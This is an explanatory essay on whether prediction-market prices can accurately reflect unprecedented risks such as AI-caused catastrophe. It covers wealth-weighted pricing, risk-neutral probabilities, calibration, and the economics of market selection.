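# Can Market Prices Become Accurate About Unprecedented Risks?

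## What would it mean for a market to be right about an unprecedented risk?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Somebody who pays 60 cents for a contract on a hurricane hitting Florida this year gains 40 cents if one does and loses the 60 cents otherwise. Most people read the price as a probability, here 60%. Newspapers have begun to carry such prices. In January 2026, Dow Jones announced that it would display odds from Polymarket, a large prediction market, in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's trading records.

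Economists have long argued that market prices should be taken seriously because traders with poor judgment lose money to traders with good judgment. Over time, the people with the most money to bet should therefore be the better forecasters. This argument depends on bets being settled, so it is much less clear what it implies about an event that has never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and even less clear if the event could happen only once.

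American exchanges have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on events such as insured property losses, bankruptcies and temperatures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these exchanges. Exchanges listed about five new contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Before exchanges listed them, economists had studied such contracts in theory for decades under the name "Arrow securities."

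The usual argument for reading a market price as a probability is that trading moves the price toward an average of traders' beliefs. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 60 cents. A trader who believes the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys, while a trader who puts the chance at 50% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until it settles near an average of their beliefs, with richer traders counting for more. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that the price equals this average exactly if traders have logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics about attitudes to risk, and if the event affects their wealth only through the bet. Under other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within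 about a point of the average belief. The gap was widest for prices near $0 and $1. Contracts on unprecedented disasters will nearly always trade near $0, and a one-point error on a 2-cent contract is half its price.

The condition about wealth causes more trouble. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, writes the price of such a claim as a product:

price = probability of the event × value today of a dollar received if the event happens

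People buy insurance because a dollar is worth more to them in bad times. If a dollar after a financial collapse is worth twice as much to investors as a dollar now, a contract that pays $1 in a collapse should trade at 2 cents even when everybody puts the chance at 1%. Economists call the 2% implied by the price a risk-neutral probability. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) extracts risk-neutral probabilities from contracts on inflation, unemployment and interest rates at Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States. The correction needed to recover investors' actual estimate is probably small for next month's inflation figure, but for a catastrophe it could be larger than the estimate itself.

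### Efficient prices and accurate prices

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama defined an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information, an idea known as the efficient market hypothesis. If some public fact made a contract clearly underpriced, somebody would already have bought it. Fama conceded in the same survey that the definition was too general to test, as Campbell recounts. He told Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that nobody can say prices reflect all the information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be." Taking that stance requires a theory of how investors value risk. If the actual price differs from the theoretical one, either the market is inefficient or the theory is wrong, and a researcher can't tell which from the price alone. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem.

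The problem nearly disappears in a few settings. Econlib's biographical entry *Eugene Fama* describes a test that uses soccer betting at half-time. Play stops, so no news arrives, but betting continues. If the odds had already absorbed the first half, they should not drift during the break. The break is so short that a theory of risk hardly matters.

Nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe, which makes it difficult to infer a forecast from financial prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity soon. Since rates were low, they suggested that either such AI is unlikely in the next few decades or the market is badly wrong. Another possibility, based on Fama's point, is that the model connecting interest rates to AI is wrong.

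Efficiency is also a weaker property than it sounds, because an efficient price reflects only the information that exists. If nobody knows much about whether AI agents could bring down a national power grid, the efficient price of a contract on that event could be far from the price that better-informed people would settle on.

### Balancing, informing and selecting

A market price might get closer to the truth than the people trading. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish three ways a market can predict. It can balance beliefs, so that one trader's overestimate offsets another's underestimate and the price is more accurate than either. It can spread information, because a trader who sees a price jump will suspect that somebody has learned something and revise her own estimate. And it can select, because trading moves wealth toward people with more accurate beliefs,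 whose beliefs then have more influence on the price.

Balancing works only to the extent that traders' errors cancel. If traders all read the same newspapers, any mistake they share stays in the average. Spreading information can at best pool what traders already know. Selection also uses what actually happened. Of the three, only selection is supposed to make prices converge on the truth even when they start far from it and nobody changes their mind.

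The promise has conditions that matter a great deal for unprecedented risks. In Blume and Easley's model, the same kind of event recurs with fixed probabilities, and traders bet on it every time. When traders are equally patient, prices move toward the belief closest to those probabilities. If everybody is wrong, the price ends up at the least wrong belief in the market.

Blume and Easley remark that in this model "it is not obvious what it means to price an Arrow security" correctly, because the price depends on attitudes to risk as well as on probabilities. They avoid this problem by assuming that the total quantity of goods is the same whatever happens, so that people are uncertain only about who gets what. The correct price then equals the true probability. A catastrophe severely violates that assumption because it reduces the total quantity of goods.

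They also doubt that selection explains the good record of election markets such as the Iowa Electronic Market. Traders learning from prices may explain at least as much of it, so an accurate election market is not, on its own, evidence that selection works.

### Sorting risks by feedback

Market selection depends on outcomes that settle bets and so move wealth between traders who disagreed. Some risks produce far more of these outcomes than others.

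| Type of risk | Example | AI example | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Tomorrow's rain; a football match | Which company's model leads a public ranking this month | Bets settle daily or monthly, with both "Yes" and "No" outcomes |
| Rare but repeated | A major earthquake; a government defaulting on its debt | A death in a driverless-car crash | Some bets settle "Yes," perhaps years apart |
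| First of its kind but survivable | A country leaving the euro | A large financial or infrastructure failure caused by AI | Every bet settles "No" until the event happens |
| Terminal | A civilization-ending asteroid | Human extinction caused by AI | "Yes" never pays, because nobody is left to collect |

A yearly contract on whether AI will cause a blackout settles every December, even if no such blackout has ever happened. Each "No" outcome moves money to the people who bet against the blackout, whether they had thought carefully about the risk or simply assumed that new things don't happen.

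Whether an event is unprecedented depends on how it is described. The first blackout caused by AI would also be one of many blackouts. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 looked unique but was also an instance of failed negotiations, of states withdrawing from international agreements, and of forced currency conversions. Statisticians call the group of past cases that a forecaster uses a reference class, and choosing one is notoriously hard. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with the chance that a woman named Alice will die within a year. Her age, blood pressure, job and weight each put her in a different group with a different death rate, and combining everything known about her leaves a group too small to give a reliable rate.

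Human extinction caused by AI is a far more extreme case. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, that it has no reference class. They consider the obvious candidates, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and find that none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

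Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI extinction with an asteroid impact, which is also a terminal risk. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. So a terminal risk can have a well-supported probability even though no bet on it could ever pay out. We have evidence about asteroid risk without feedback, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's view we have hardly any of either for AI extinction.

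### Accuracy when there is only one outcome

Suppose a contract on a large AI-caused financial crash in 2027 trades at 5 cents, and no crash happens. That price might have been right, but so might 1 cent or 20 cents. A crash wouldn't have refuted the price either, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

A single outcome does give some evidence about which forecast was better, but a crash gives much more than a quiet year. A crash would favor a forecaster who had said 5% over one who had said 1%, by five to one. A quiet year favors the 1% forecaster by only 99 to 95. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on past questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to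 an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, by a bit less than four to one, but it does not prove that 2.3% was an unreasonable forecast.

What people usually check instead is calibration, which is a property of many forecasts together. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a simple definition. A set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen:

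p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Here each p is a forecast, and each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Of 200 contracts that trade at 5 cents, ten should pay. The formula is useless for a single event, because only a forecast of 0 or 1 can pass.

Calibration is a weak test even over many events. *On Individual Risk* (2014), by the statistician Philip Dawid, gives the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Prediction markets have a similar problem. *Whether Is Not When* reports that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved "No." A price that stays low on an event that never happens counts as a success, so a high overall score is little evidence that prices gave warning of the events that did happen.

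Calibration on one subject also doesn't guarantee calibration on another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades, finds that prices on political contracts are persistently too close to 50%, while prices on short-range weather contracts are too far from it. Given this difference, it would be strange to assume that the price of a contract on an AI disaster would match the disaster's probability.

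Accuracy is even harder to check when probabilities are very small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousand-fold. They estimate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before a standard scoring rule would reliably rank the better one higher. That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. Traders who disagree bet on the same question, which removes a lot of noise, and a rough calculation then gives something nearer a hundred thousand, which is still far more forecasts than anyone will ever make about extinction.

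A one-time event may not have a true probability for the market to find. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God picked the rainy days at random before time began. The weather records would look the same in both worlds. Data can show that a forecasting model is wrong on average over a large group of cases, and two people whose models differ on many cases can use such groups to correct their models until they nearly agree. Roth and colleagues note that this guarantees agreement but not truth. Höltgen goes further, arguing that every probability, even that of a die roll, comes from some method of simplifying the situation and predicting from it.

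It is still meaningful to put a number on AI catastrophe. Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to events that don't repeat, including this one, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But for a terminal risk, a price can be right only in the sense that, after correction for how much a dollar would be worth if the catastrophe happened, it matches the probability supported by the best available evidence and reasoning. People can examine that reasoning and check how the same methods did on similar questions, but they cannot judge the price by waiting for the outcome.

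Selection could still help if people who win money on ordinary questions about AI also judge its extreme risks better. The 2022 tournament offers an early check. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on them with that person's long-run estimates. The correlations were all close to zero. These are only a few short-range questions, and the next batch resolves in 2030, but so far track records don't help identify whose estimates to trust.

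## Whose belief does a market price express?

Blume and Easley derive the price of an event contract from a small imaginary market with two possible outcomes. Traders can buy a Yes contract, which pays $1 if the first outcome occurs, or a No contract, which pays $1 if the second does. One of each always pays $1, so the two prices must add up to $1, ignoring interest. Every trader has logarithmic utility, which means that doubling her money is worth the same to her whether she starts with a thousand dollars or a million.

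Suppose one of these traders gives the event a probability of p, and the Yes contract costs q. If she spends a fraction x of her money on Yes and the rest on No, the event multiplies her money by x/q, and its absence multiplies her money by (1 − x)/(1 − q). She picks the x that maximizes her expected utility:

p × log(x/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − x)/(1 − q))

The best choice is x = p, which does not depend on the price. A trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance spends 5% of her money on Yes and 95% on No, whether Yes costs 2 cents or 20 cents.

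That makes it easy to add everybody up. A trader with w₁ dollars and belief p₁ spends p₁w₁ dollars on Yes, which buys p₁w₁/q contracts. All the traders together have W dollars, and Blume and Easley assume that this total is the same whether or not the event happens. As a group, then, the traders must hold exactly W Yes contracts, because those contracts have to pay out W dollars if the event happens. Setting the number they buy equal to W gives:

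q = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ) / W

The price is the wealth-weighted belief: each trader's probability, counted in proportion to her share of the money. (In the full example, traders also spend part of their wealth each period. If they are all equally patient, they spend the same fraction and it cancels.)

Suppose three groups of traders can trade a contract on a disaster. The first group has 80% of the money and believes the chance of the disaster is 1%. The second has 15% of the money and believes the chance is 5%, and the third has 5% of the money and believes the chance is 30%.

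0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 0.8% + 0.75% + 1.5% = 3.05%

The market price is 3%, but nobody in this market believes that number. Nearly half of the price comes from the group with a twentieth of the money, but the price is still far below 12%, the unweighted average of the three beliefs. The price is an average weighted by wealth, and Blume and Easley point out that there is "no reason for this average to be correct," because the initial wealth shares are arbitrary. Their case for markets depends on how trading later changes those shares.

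This price depends on very large bets. If the three groups have $1,000 between them, the 1% group sells about 555 Yes contracts to the other two. It gains $17 if there is no disaster and loses $538 of its $800 if there is one. Few real investors would risk two-thirds of their wealth for a 2% return. If the 1% group brought only a tenth of its money to this market, the price would be 8.3 cents, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. The weights in the formula are therefore better understood as the money people are willing to commit than as their total wealth.

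When traders start with different beliefs, a price formed this way can also move less than new information warrants, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009) show in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*. If the same three groups first traded just after a report that tripled everyone's odds of disaster, the price would be 7.2 cents. A single forecaster who started at 3.05% and also tripled their odds would move to 8.6%.

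### Traders who are bolder or more cautious

*Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (He and Treich) proves that the formula is exact only for logarithmic utility. Economists describe attitudes to risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for somebody who cares only about expected winnings, 1 for logarithmic utility, and higher for more cautious people.

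Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, works out the case of 0, in which traders are risk-neutral and each bets her whole budget on whichever side she thinks is underpriced. The price then equals the share of the money held by people who think Yes is underpriced. For the three groups above, it is 5 cents. At that price, only the 30% group, which has 5% of the money, strictly prefers Yes, and the middle group is indifferent. If the 30% group became certain of disaster, the price would stay at 5 cents, because its members had already bet everything. With logarithmic traders, it would rise to 6.55 cents.

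In Manski's market, the price only sets bounds on the average belief. If the price is q, the average lies between q² and 2q − q². At 50 cents, that range is 25% to 75%, and at 3 cents it is 0.09% to 5.9%. Manski concludes that prices near 0 or 1 are very informative, since the range is narrow in percentage points. For a disaster, though, the ratio between the top and bottom of the range matters more than the difference, and that ratio grows as the price falls, from 3 at 50 cents to about 66 at 3 cents.

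Manski's first draft prompted two quick replies. One of them, Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004), shows that the gap between price and average belief shrinks as risk aversion rises to 1, where it disappears. Above 1 the gap reverses, and the price of an unlikely event falls below the average belief. Using published estimates of risk aversion between 0.68 and 0.97 and a plausible spread of beliefs, Gjerstad finds prices within 0.8 cents of the average. That's reassuring for elections, but Gjerstad's examples all have average beliefs between 30% and 70%, far above the price of a typical disaster contract.

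Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case a "worst-case scenario" because people don't bet everything whenever they see a small edge. They check this against an online football contest in which players entered 1.4 million estimates of a team's chance of winning. Real-money prices on the same games were close to the players' average estimate, but a little further from 50%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model fits this pattern best with a risk aversion of about 5, but it fits a second dataset, on people's expectations of the stock market, better with 1 or 2.

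I think the replies are right about ordinary contracts, but the three groups show why they don't settle the question for disasters. With risk aversion of 4, all three groups bet much less, but the 30% group cuts back the most, and the price is about 1.7 cents. The same people, with the same beliefs and money, produce a price of 1.7, 3 or 5 cents depending on their risk aversion.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) offers a different defense. It accepts that, as Manski shows, the price isn't the average belief, and replies, "But who said it was?" It argues that the price only has to predict well, and that Manski offers no better way of combining what traders know. This is a good answer when there is a long record of prices and outcomes. Without one, the only reason to trust a price is an account of how it forms, and that account depends on the assumptions about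 risk.

Real markets add smaller distortions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics, lists conditions under which a price equals a probability: risk-neutral traders who start from the same beliefs, competitive trading, no fees and enough money in the market. If all traders start from the same beliefs, it hardly matters whose belief the price expresses. Trading costs also take a larger share of the price of cheap contracts. A one-cent gap between the best offers to buy and sell is 2% of the price at 50 cents and a third of the price at 3 cents.

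### Why a disaster contract costs more than its odds

So far the event has only moved money between traders, but a real disaster also makes people poorer, which makes an extra dollar worth more to them. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how much more. If the coefficient is 4, a 1% fall in consumption raises the value of an extra dollar by about 4%, and a 30% fall multiplies that value by 1/0.7⁴, or about 4.2.

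Suppose everybody agrees that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening this year and would cut consumption by 30%. The Yes contract is worth 0.02 × 4.2 = 0.083, and the No contract is worth 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Together they come to 1.063, because even a guaranteed dollar is worth more when a disaster might happen. Dividing by that total gives the price as a share of a guaranteed dollar:

0.083 / 1.063 = 7.8%

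Somebody who took this risk-neutral probability at face value would think the disaster about four times as likely as anybody in the market does. The gap depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can observe directly, as these prices for the same 2% risk show:

| Fall in consumption | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 cents | 2.5 cents | 3.0 cents |
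| 30% | 2.8 cents | 4.0 cents | 7.8 cents |
| 40% | 3.3 cents | 5.4 cents | 13.6 cents |

To recover the 2% from the price, a reader has to know which cell she is in. For a hurricane, she could make a decent guess. For a large financial failure caused by AI, she would have to guess both the damage and the probability from a single number, the price.

By contrast, prices understate the probability of events that would make everyone richer. If AI had a 10% chance of making everybody twice as rich as they would otherwise be, a contract paying $1 in that event would trade at about 0.7 cents with risk aversion of 4, because people that rich would value an extra dollar much less.

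The distorted number is more useful for some purposes. A Minneapolis Fed summary on economic outlooks argues that policymakers should rely on risk-neutral probabilities because their decisions should take into account that resources are worth more in a recession than in a boom. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing blackouts might reasonably want the 7.8%, but she would be wrong to report it as the chance of a blackout.

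### How a few optimists can lower the price

Chen, Joslin and Tran (2010), in *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, model disagreement and scarcity together. In their model, a disaster cuts total consumption by 40%, everyone has a risk aversion of 4, and people can insure against anything. Pessimists put the annual chance of a disaster at 1.7%, or about once in 60 years, while optimists put it at 0.1%, or once in a thousand years.

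If pessimists own all the wealth, they are willing to pay about 13 cents a year for $1 of disaster insurance. They also demand an extra return of 4.7% a year, called the equity premium, for holding shares instead of safe bonds. An optimist who thinks the risk is one in a thousand considers 13 cents far too high a price, so she sells insurance. The equity premium falls to 2.7% when optimists own 10% of the wealth and to 1.7% when they own 20%.

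The effect is so large because the value of a dollar rises steeply as losses grow. Insurance that reduces a pessimist's loss from 40% to 35% cuts the equity premium she demands by 40%. The optimists take on this risk by selling insurance worth up to 40% of their wealth, and a disaster would cut their consumption by 70%.

A price can badly mislead someone who assumes that all investors agree. When optimists hold 20% of the wealth, insurance costs about 7 cents. The wealth-weighted belief has fallen only from 1.7% to 1.4%, but the price has nearly halved. An analyst who applied the old ratio of price to probability would conclude that investors put the risk at 0.9%. In the published version of their paper, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2012) warn that disaster probabilities drawn from asset prices will "disproportionately reflect the beliefs of a small group of optimists."

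Greater fear among the majority doesn't necessarily raise the equity premium. When Chen and colleagues raise the pessimists' estimate to 2.5%, the premium is 6.8% if pessimists own everything, but it drops below 1% once optimists have more than 8.5% of the wealth. So if optimists had 10%, the premium would be lower after the majority became more worried, because frightened people buy more insurance.

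The result depends on optimists being able to sell all that insurance. Chen and colleagues note that real sellers would probably have to post collateral, which makes the trade more expensive. Optimists also have much less influence in models where some risks cannot be insured. Very little insurance against AI disasters exists, so this mechanism is probably weaker there than in the model. Still, market prices can imply little risk even when the investors who hold most of the money are worried.

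### Rich traders and well-informed traders

In every version of the model, a trader's influence on the price depends on money, not knowledge. For example, an engineer who has studied power-grid failures for twenty years might put the chance of an AI-caused blackout at 10% and have $20,000 to trade, while an investor who has never thought much about it puts the chance at 0.1% and has $2 million. With logarithmic utility, the price would be 0.2 cents.

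Wealth could still be a good proxy for judgment if people got rich by forecasting well. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) describes a market where some traders instead get very rich from bold bets that happen to pay off, and the price follows their beliefs rather than the true probability. This result is partly built in, because the model defines the true probability as the unweighted average of everyone's beliefs, so any weighting by wealth pulls the price away from it. The model is still a reason to worry about prices shaped by fortunes that come from luck, and the people with the most money to bet on AI mostly didn't earn it by forecasting disasters.

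The best reply is that traders with more money have more reason to do research. A logarithmic trader who bets as if a risk were 1% when it is really 3% does about as badly as if she had lost 1.3% of her stake. For somebody with $1,000, that is $13, which isn't worth an afternoon's reading. For a fund with $1 billion, it is $13 million, enough to hire a lot of engineers. The fund can start out knowing nothing about power grids, as long as it notices that being wrong is expensive.

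*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) offers some evidence for this from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. The traders were very different from the electorate: 86% were male and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, which suggests they were betting on the candidate they supported. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighborhoods voted. Kalshi's prices in the presidential race were more accurate than every poll-based forecast that Crane and Strumpf examined.

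The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds, because Donald Trump won the national race and all seven battleground states, and those outcomes were closely linked. Any forecaster who gave Trump somewhat better odds would have scored well on all of them. I find the finding about who moves prices more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on who won. It shows that unrepresentative traders can still produce an unbiased price, provided the people with most of the money at stake are trying to make a profit.

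That condition seems to require a fair amount of money. On PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, bets in 2016 followed party registration more closely. Kalshi did worse than the polling site FiveThirtyEight on 24 House races, where the contracts drew less than $250,000 in total. By the arithmetic above, a trader who put $250,000 into a contract on an AI-caused blackout would gain about $3,000 from learning that the chance was 3% rather than 1%, which wouldn't pay for much research into a kind of failure nobody has seen.

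## How do markets move wealth toward better forecasters?

The idea that markets reward good judgment with money dates from the 1950s and began as an argument about firms. Critics of economic theory complained that managers lack the information needed to maximize profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that they don't need it, because firms that happen to make good choices make money and survive, whatever their reasons. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic later, even though no traveler planned a route.

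Alchian added two qualifications. Survivors only have to beat their actual competitors, so somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf." And some survivors are just lucky. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have been ahead the whole time. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the bold and lucky.

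In 1953, Milton Friedman popularized the argument about firms. Blume and Easley say that economists often wrongly credit him with the version about forecasters too. But he came close to it when writing about currencies. According to Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3*, he argued that speculators who buy overvalued currencies and sell undervalued ones lose money and soon have to find other work.

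In 1964, the economist Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasters, writing that if any group of traders were consistently better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight." Fama (1965) argued similarly in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* that sophisticated traders can stop a bubble before it gets going by selling when a price rises above the share's underlying value. He thought that the traders' resources mattered more than their number, and that one well-informed, well-funded specialist for each stock might be enough. He defined a superior analyst as someone whose gains consistently beat the market's over many periods.

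Blume and Easley write in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that the argument "sounds compelling" but that nobody had formally investigated it until recently. They started thinking about it in 1981 and published their first results in 1992.

### What one bet does to two fortunes

In the two-outcome market from the previous section, a logarithmic trader who gives the event probability p and pays q for Yes multiplies her money by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

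Now take two traders, Ann and Bob. They face the same price, so the price cancels when we divide Ann's new wealth by Bob's:

new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × (Ann's probability for what happened / Bob's probability for what happened)

Suppose Ann has $100 and thinks the event has a 30% chance, while Bob has $900 and thinks it has a 20% chance. The price is 21 cents. If the event happens, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's is multiplied by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Ann now has $143 and Bob has $857, and the next contract costs 21.4 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is multiplied by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Ann now has $89 and Bob has $911, and the price falls to 20.9 cents.

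Blume and Easley noticed that this is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose an onlooker who never trades thinks there's a 10% chance that Ann's number is right and a 90% chance that Bob's is, so her forecast is 21%. If the event happens, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds on Ann by 1.5, which raises her confidence in Ann from 10% to 14.3% and her forecast to 21.4%. Her confidence in each trader always equals that trader's share of the money, and her forecast always equals the price. The starting wealth shares correspond to her prior, the probabilities she holds before seeing any evidence.

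Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, states the same result for a whole history of outcomes. When traders are equally patient, the probability that prices imply for the history is the average of the probabilities traders gave it, weighted by their starting shares. He also proves that when attitudes to risk differ, the price of a long history stays within fixed multiples of the probability the Bayesian onlooker would give it, as long as total resources stay within limits.

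This implies a guarantee that holds even if the world's probabilities aren't stable. If Ann starts with a tenth of the money, the probability of any history implied by prices is at least a tenth of the probability Ann gave it. Over a thousand rounds, that is an average shortfall of at most about 0.2% per round.

But the whole shortfall could also occur in one round. Suppose Ann has a tenth of the money and gives a disaster a 10% chance, while the people with the rest of the money give it practically none. The contract trades at 1 cent the day before the disaster, and the guarantee still holds.

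### How fast the money moves

Suppose the event really does have a 30% chance each round, so Ann is right. Her wealth relative to Bob's goes up by a factor of 1.5 three times in ten and down by a factor of 0.875 the rest of the time. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so the average change per round is:

0.3 × log(1.5) + 0.7 × log(0.875) = 0.122 − 0.093 = 0.028

This number is the relative entropy of Bob's belief, a measure of how far it lies from the truth. If the true probability is r and a trader believes p, then:

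relative entropy = r × log(r/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

Relative entropy is zero for a trader who is exactly right and positive for everyone else. The logarithm of any two traders' wealth ratio changes on average by the difference between their relative entropies.

To go from a tenth of the money to nine-tenths, Ann has to turn odds of 1:9 into 9:1, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, and dividing that by 0.028 gives about 156 rounds. Over that time the price rises from 21 cents to 29 cents. This takes about five months with a daily contract, which is fast enough to be useful, but a century and a half with a yearly one. Risks rarer than 30% bring further problems.

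Luck can hide Ann's advantage. After ten rounds, she has a 38% chance of holding a smaller share of the money than she started with. Even after 156 rounds, the chance is about 7%.

Markets take much longer to move wealth away from forecasters who make smaller errors. If Bob's probability were 25% instead of 20%, his relative entropy would be 0.0064, and the same transfer would take about 690 rounds. Halving the error roughly quadruples the time. This delay is less serious than it sounds, because a smaller pricing error does less harm while it lasts.

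### When nobody is right

If Carol, who believes the chance is 40%, replaces Ann, and she and Bob each have half the money, the price starts at 30 cents. That equals the true chance, which is still 30%, because Bob's and Carol's errors cancel.

Trading then makes the price less accurate. Bob's relative entropy is 0.028 and Carol's is 0.022, because underestimating a 30% risk by ten points gives a larger relative entropy than overestimating it by ten. Money therefore shifts toward Carol, who has nine-tenths of it after about 335 rounds on average. The price is then 38 cents and approaching 40. Selection moves the price toward the least wrong trader's belief, even if the price was more accurate when the traders' errors cancelled out.

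Traders who learn from prices might avoid this. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes a market where people naively learn from prices as they trade, and the price ends up more accurate than any individual trader. Bob and Carol would need to notice that a price of 30 cents might reflect something they don't know.

If two traders are equally wrong, neither wins for good. Suppose the true chance is 50%, Bob believes 40%, and Carol believes 60%. Their wealth ratio wanders like the score in Borel's coin game. Blume and Easley show that each trader repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the money, so the price never stops swinging between 40 and 60 cents.

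### Patience counts as much as accuracy

People also spend money, and somebody who spends faster ends up with less, however well she forecasts. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person puts on consumption next period compared with consumption now. A logarithmic trader with a discount factor of 0.95 saves and bets 95% of her wealth each period and spends the rest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in one number:

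survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy

If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. Suppose the true chance is 30% again, Ann believes 30% and has a discount factor of 0.95, and Bob believes 20% and has a discount factor of 0.98. Ann's index is −0.051 and Bob's is −0.048, so Bob gradually ends up with nearly all the wealth. The price settles at 20 cents, even though Ann's forecast was correct.

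How much this matters depends on how often bets settle. Ann's impatience costs her the same amount per year however often they settle, but she gains from her accuracy every time one does. If those discount factors are yearly and the contract settles daily, her edge in accuracy is more than 300 times as large as Bob's edge in patience. If it settles once a year, Bob's edge is larger.

### The proofs and their conditions

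Blume and Easley (1992) showed that if everybody saves at the same rate, the people who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything, according to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). If nobody bets that way, the winners might not be the best forecasters. For example, an accurate trader who bets too timidly can grow their wealth more slowly than a less accurate trader who bets the right amount.

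Sandroni showed that this problem goes away if people choose how much to save and are equally patient. Accurate forecasters then prosper and drive the others out, whatever their attitudes to risk. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends the result to any economy where markets are complete, meaning people can insure against or bet on every outcome, and total resources stay between a fixed floor and ceiling. There, only people's beliefs and patience determine who survives.

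Attitudes to risk can move a price by several cents, but they don't affect who eventually ends up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2007) explain why in *Market Competition and Selection*. Suppose Ann is certain that in the very long run the event will happen in 30% of rounds, and Bob is certain that it will happen in 20%. Each thinks the other's long run is impossible, so even if they are very cautious, each would sell everything they would own in it to have more in their own. Only one of these long runs happens, and whoever ruled it out ends up with nothing.

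The proof relies heavily on unlimited repetition. In any single round, Ann and Bob both think the event could go either way, and neither would bet everything. They are certain only about its frequency over infinitely many rounds.

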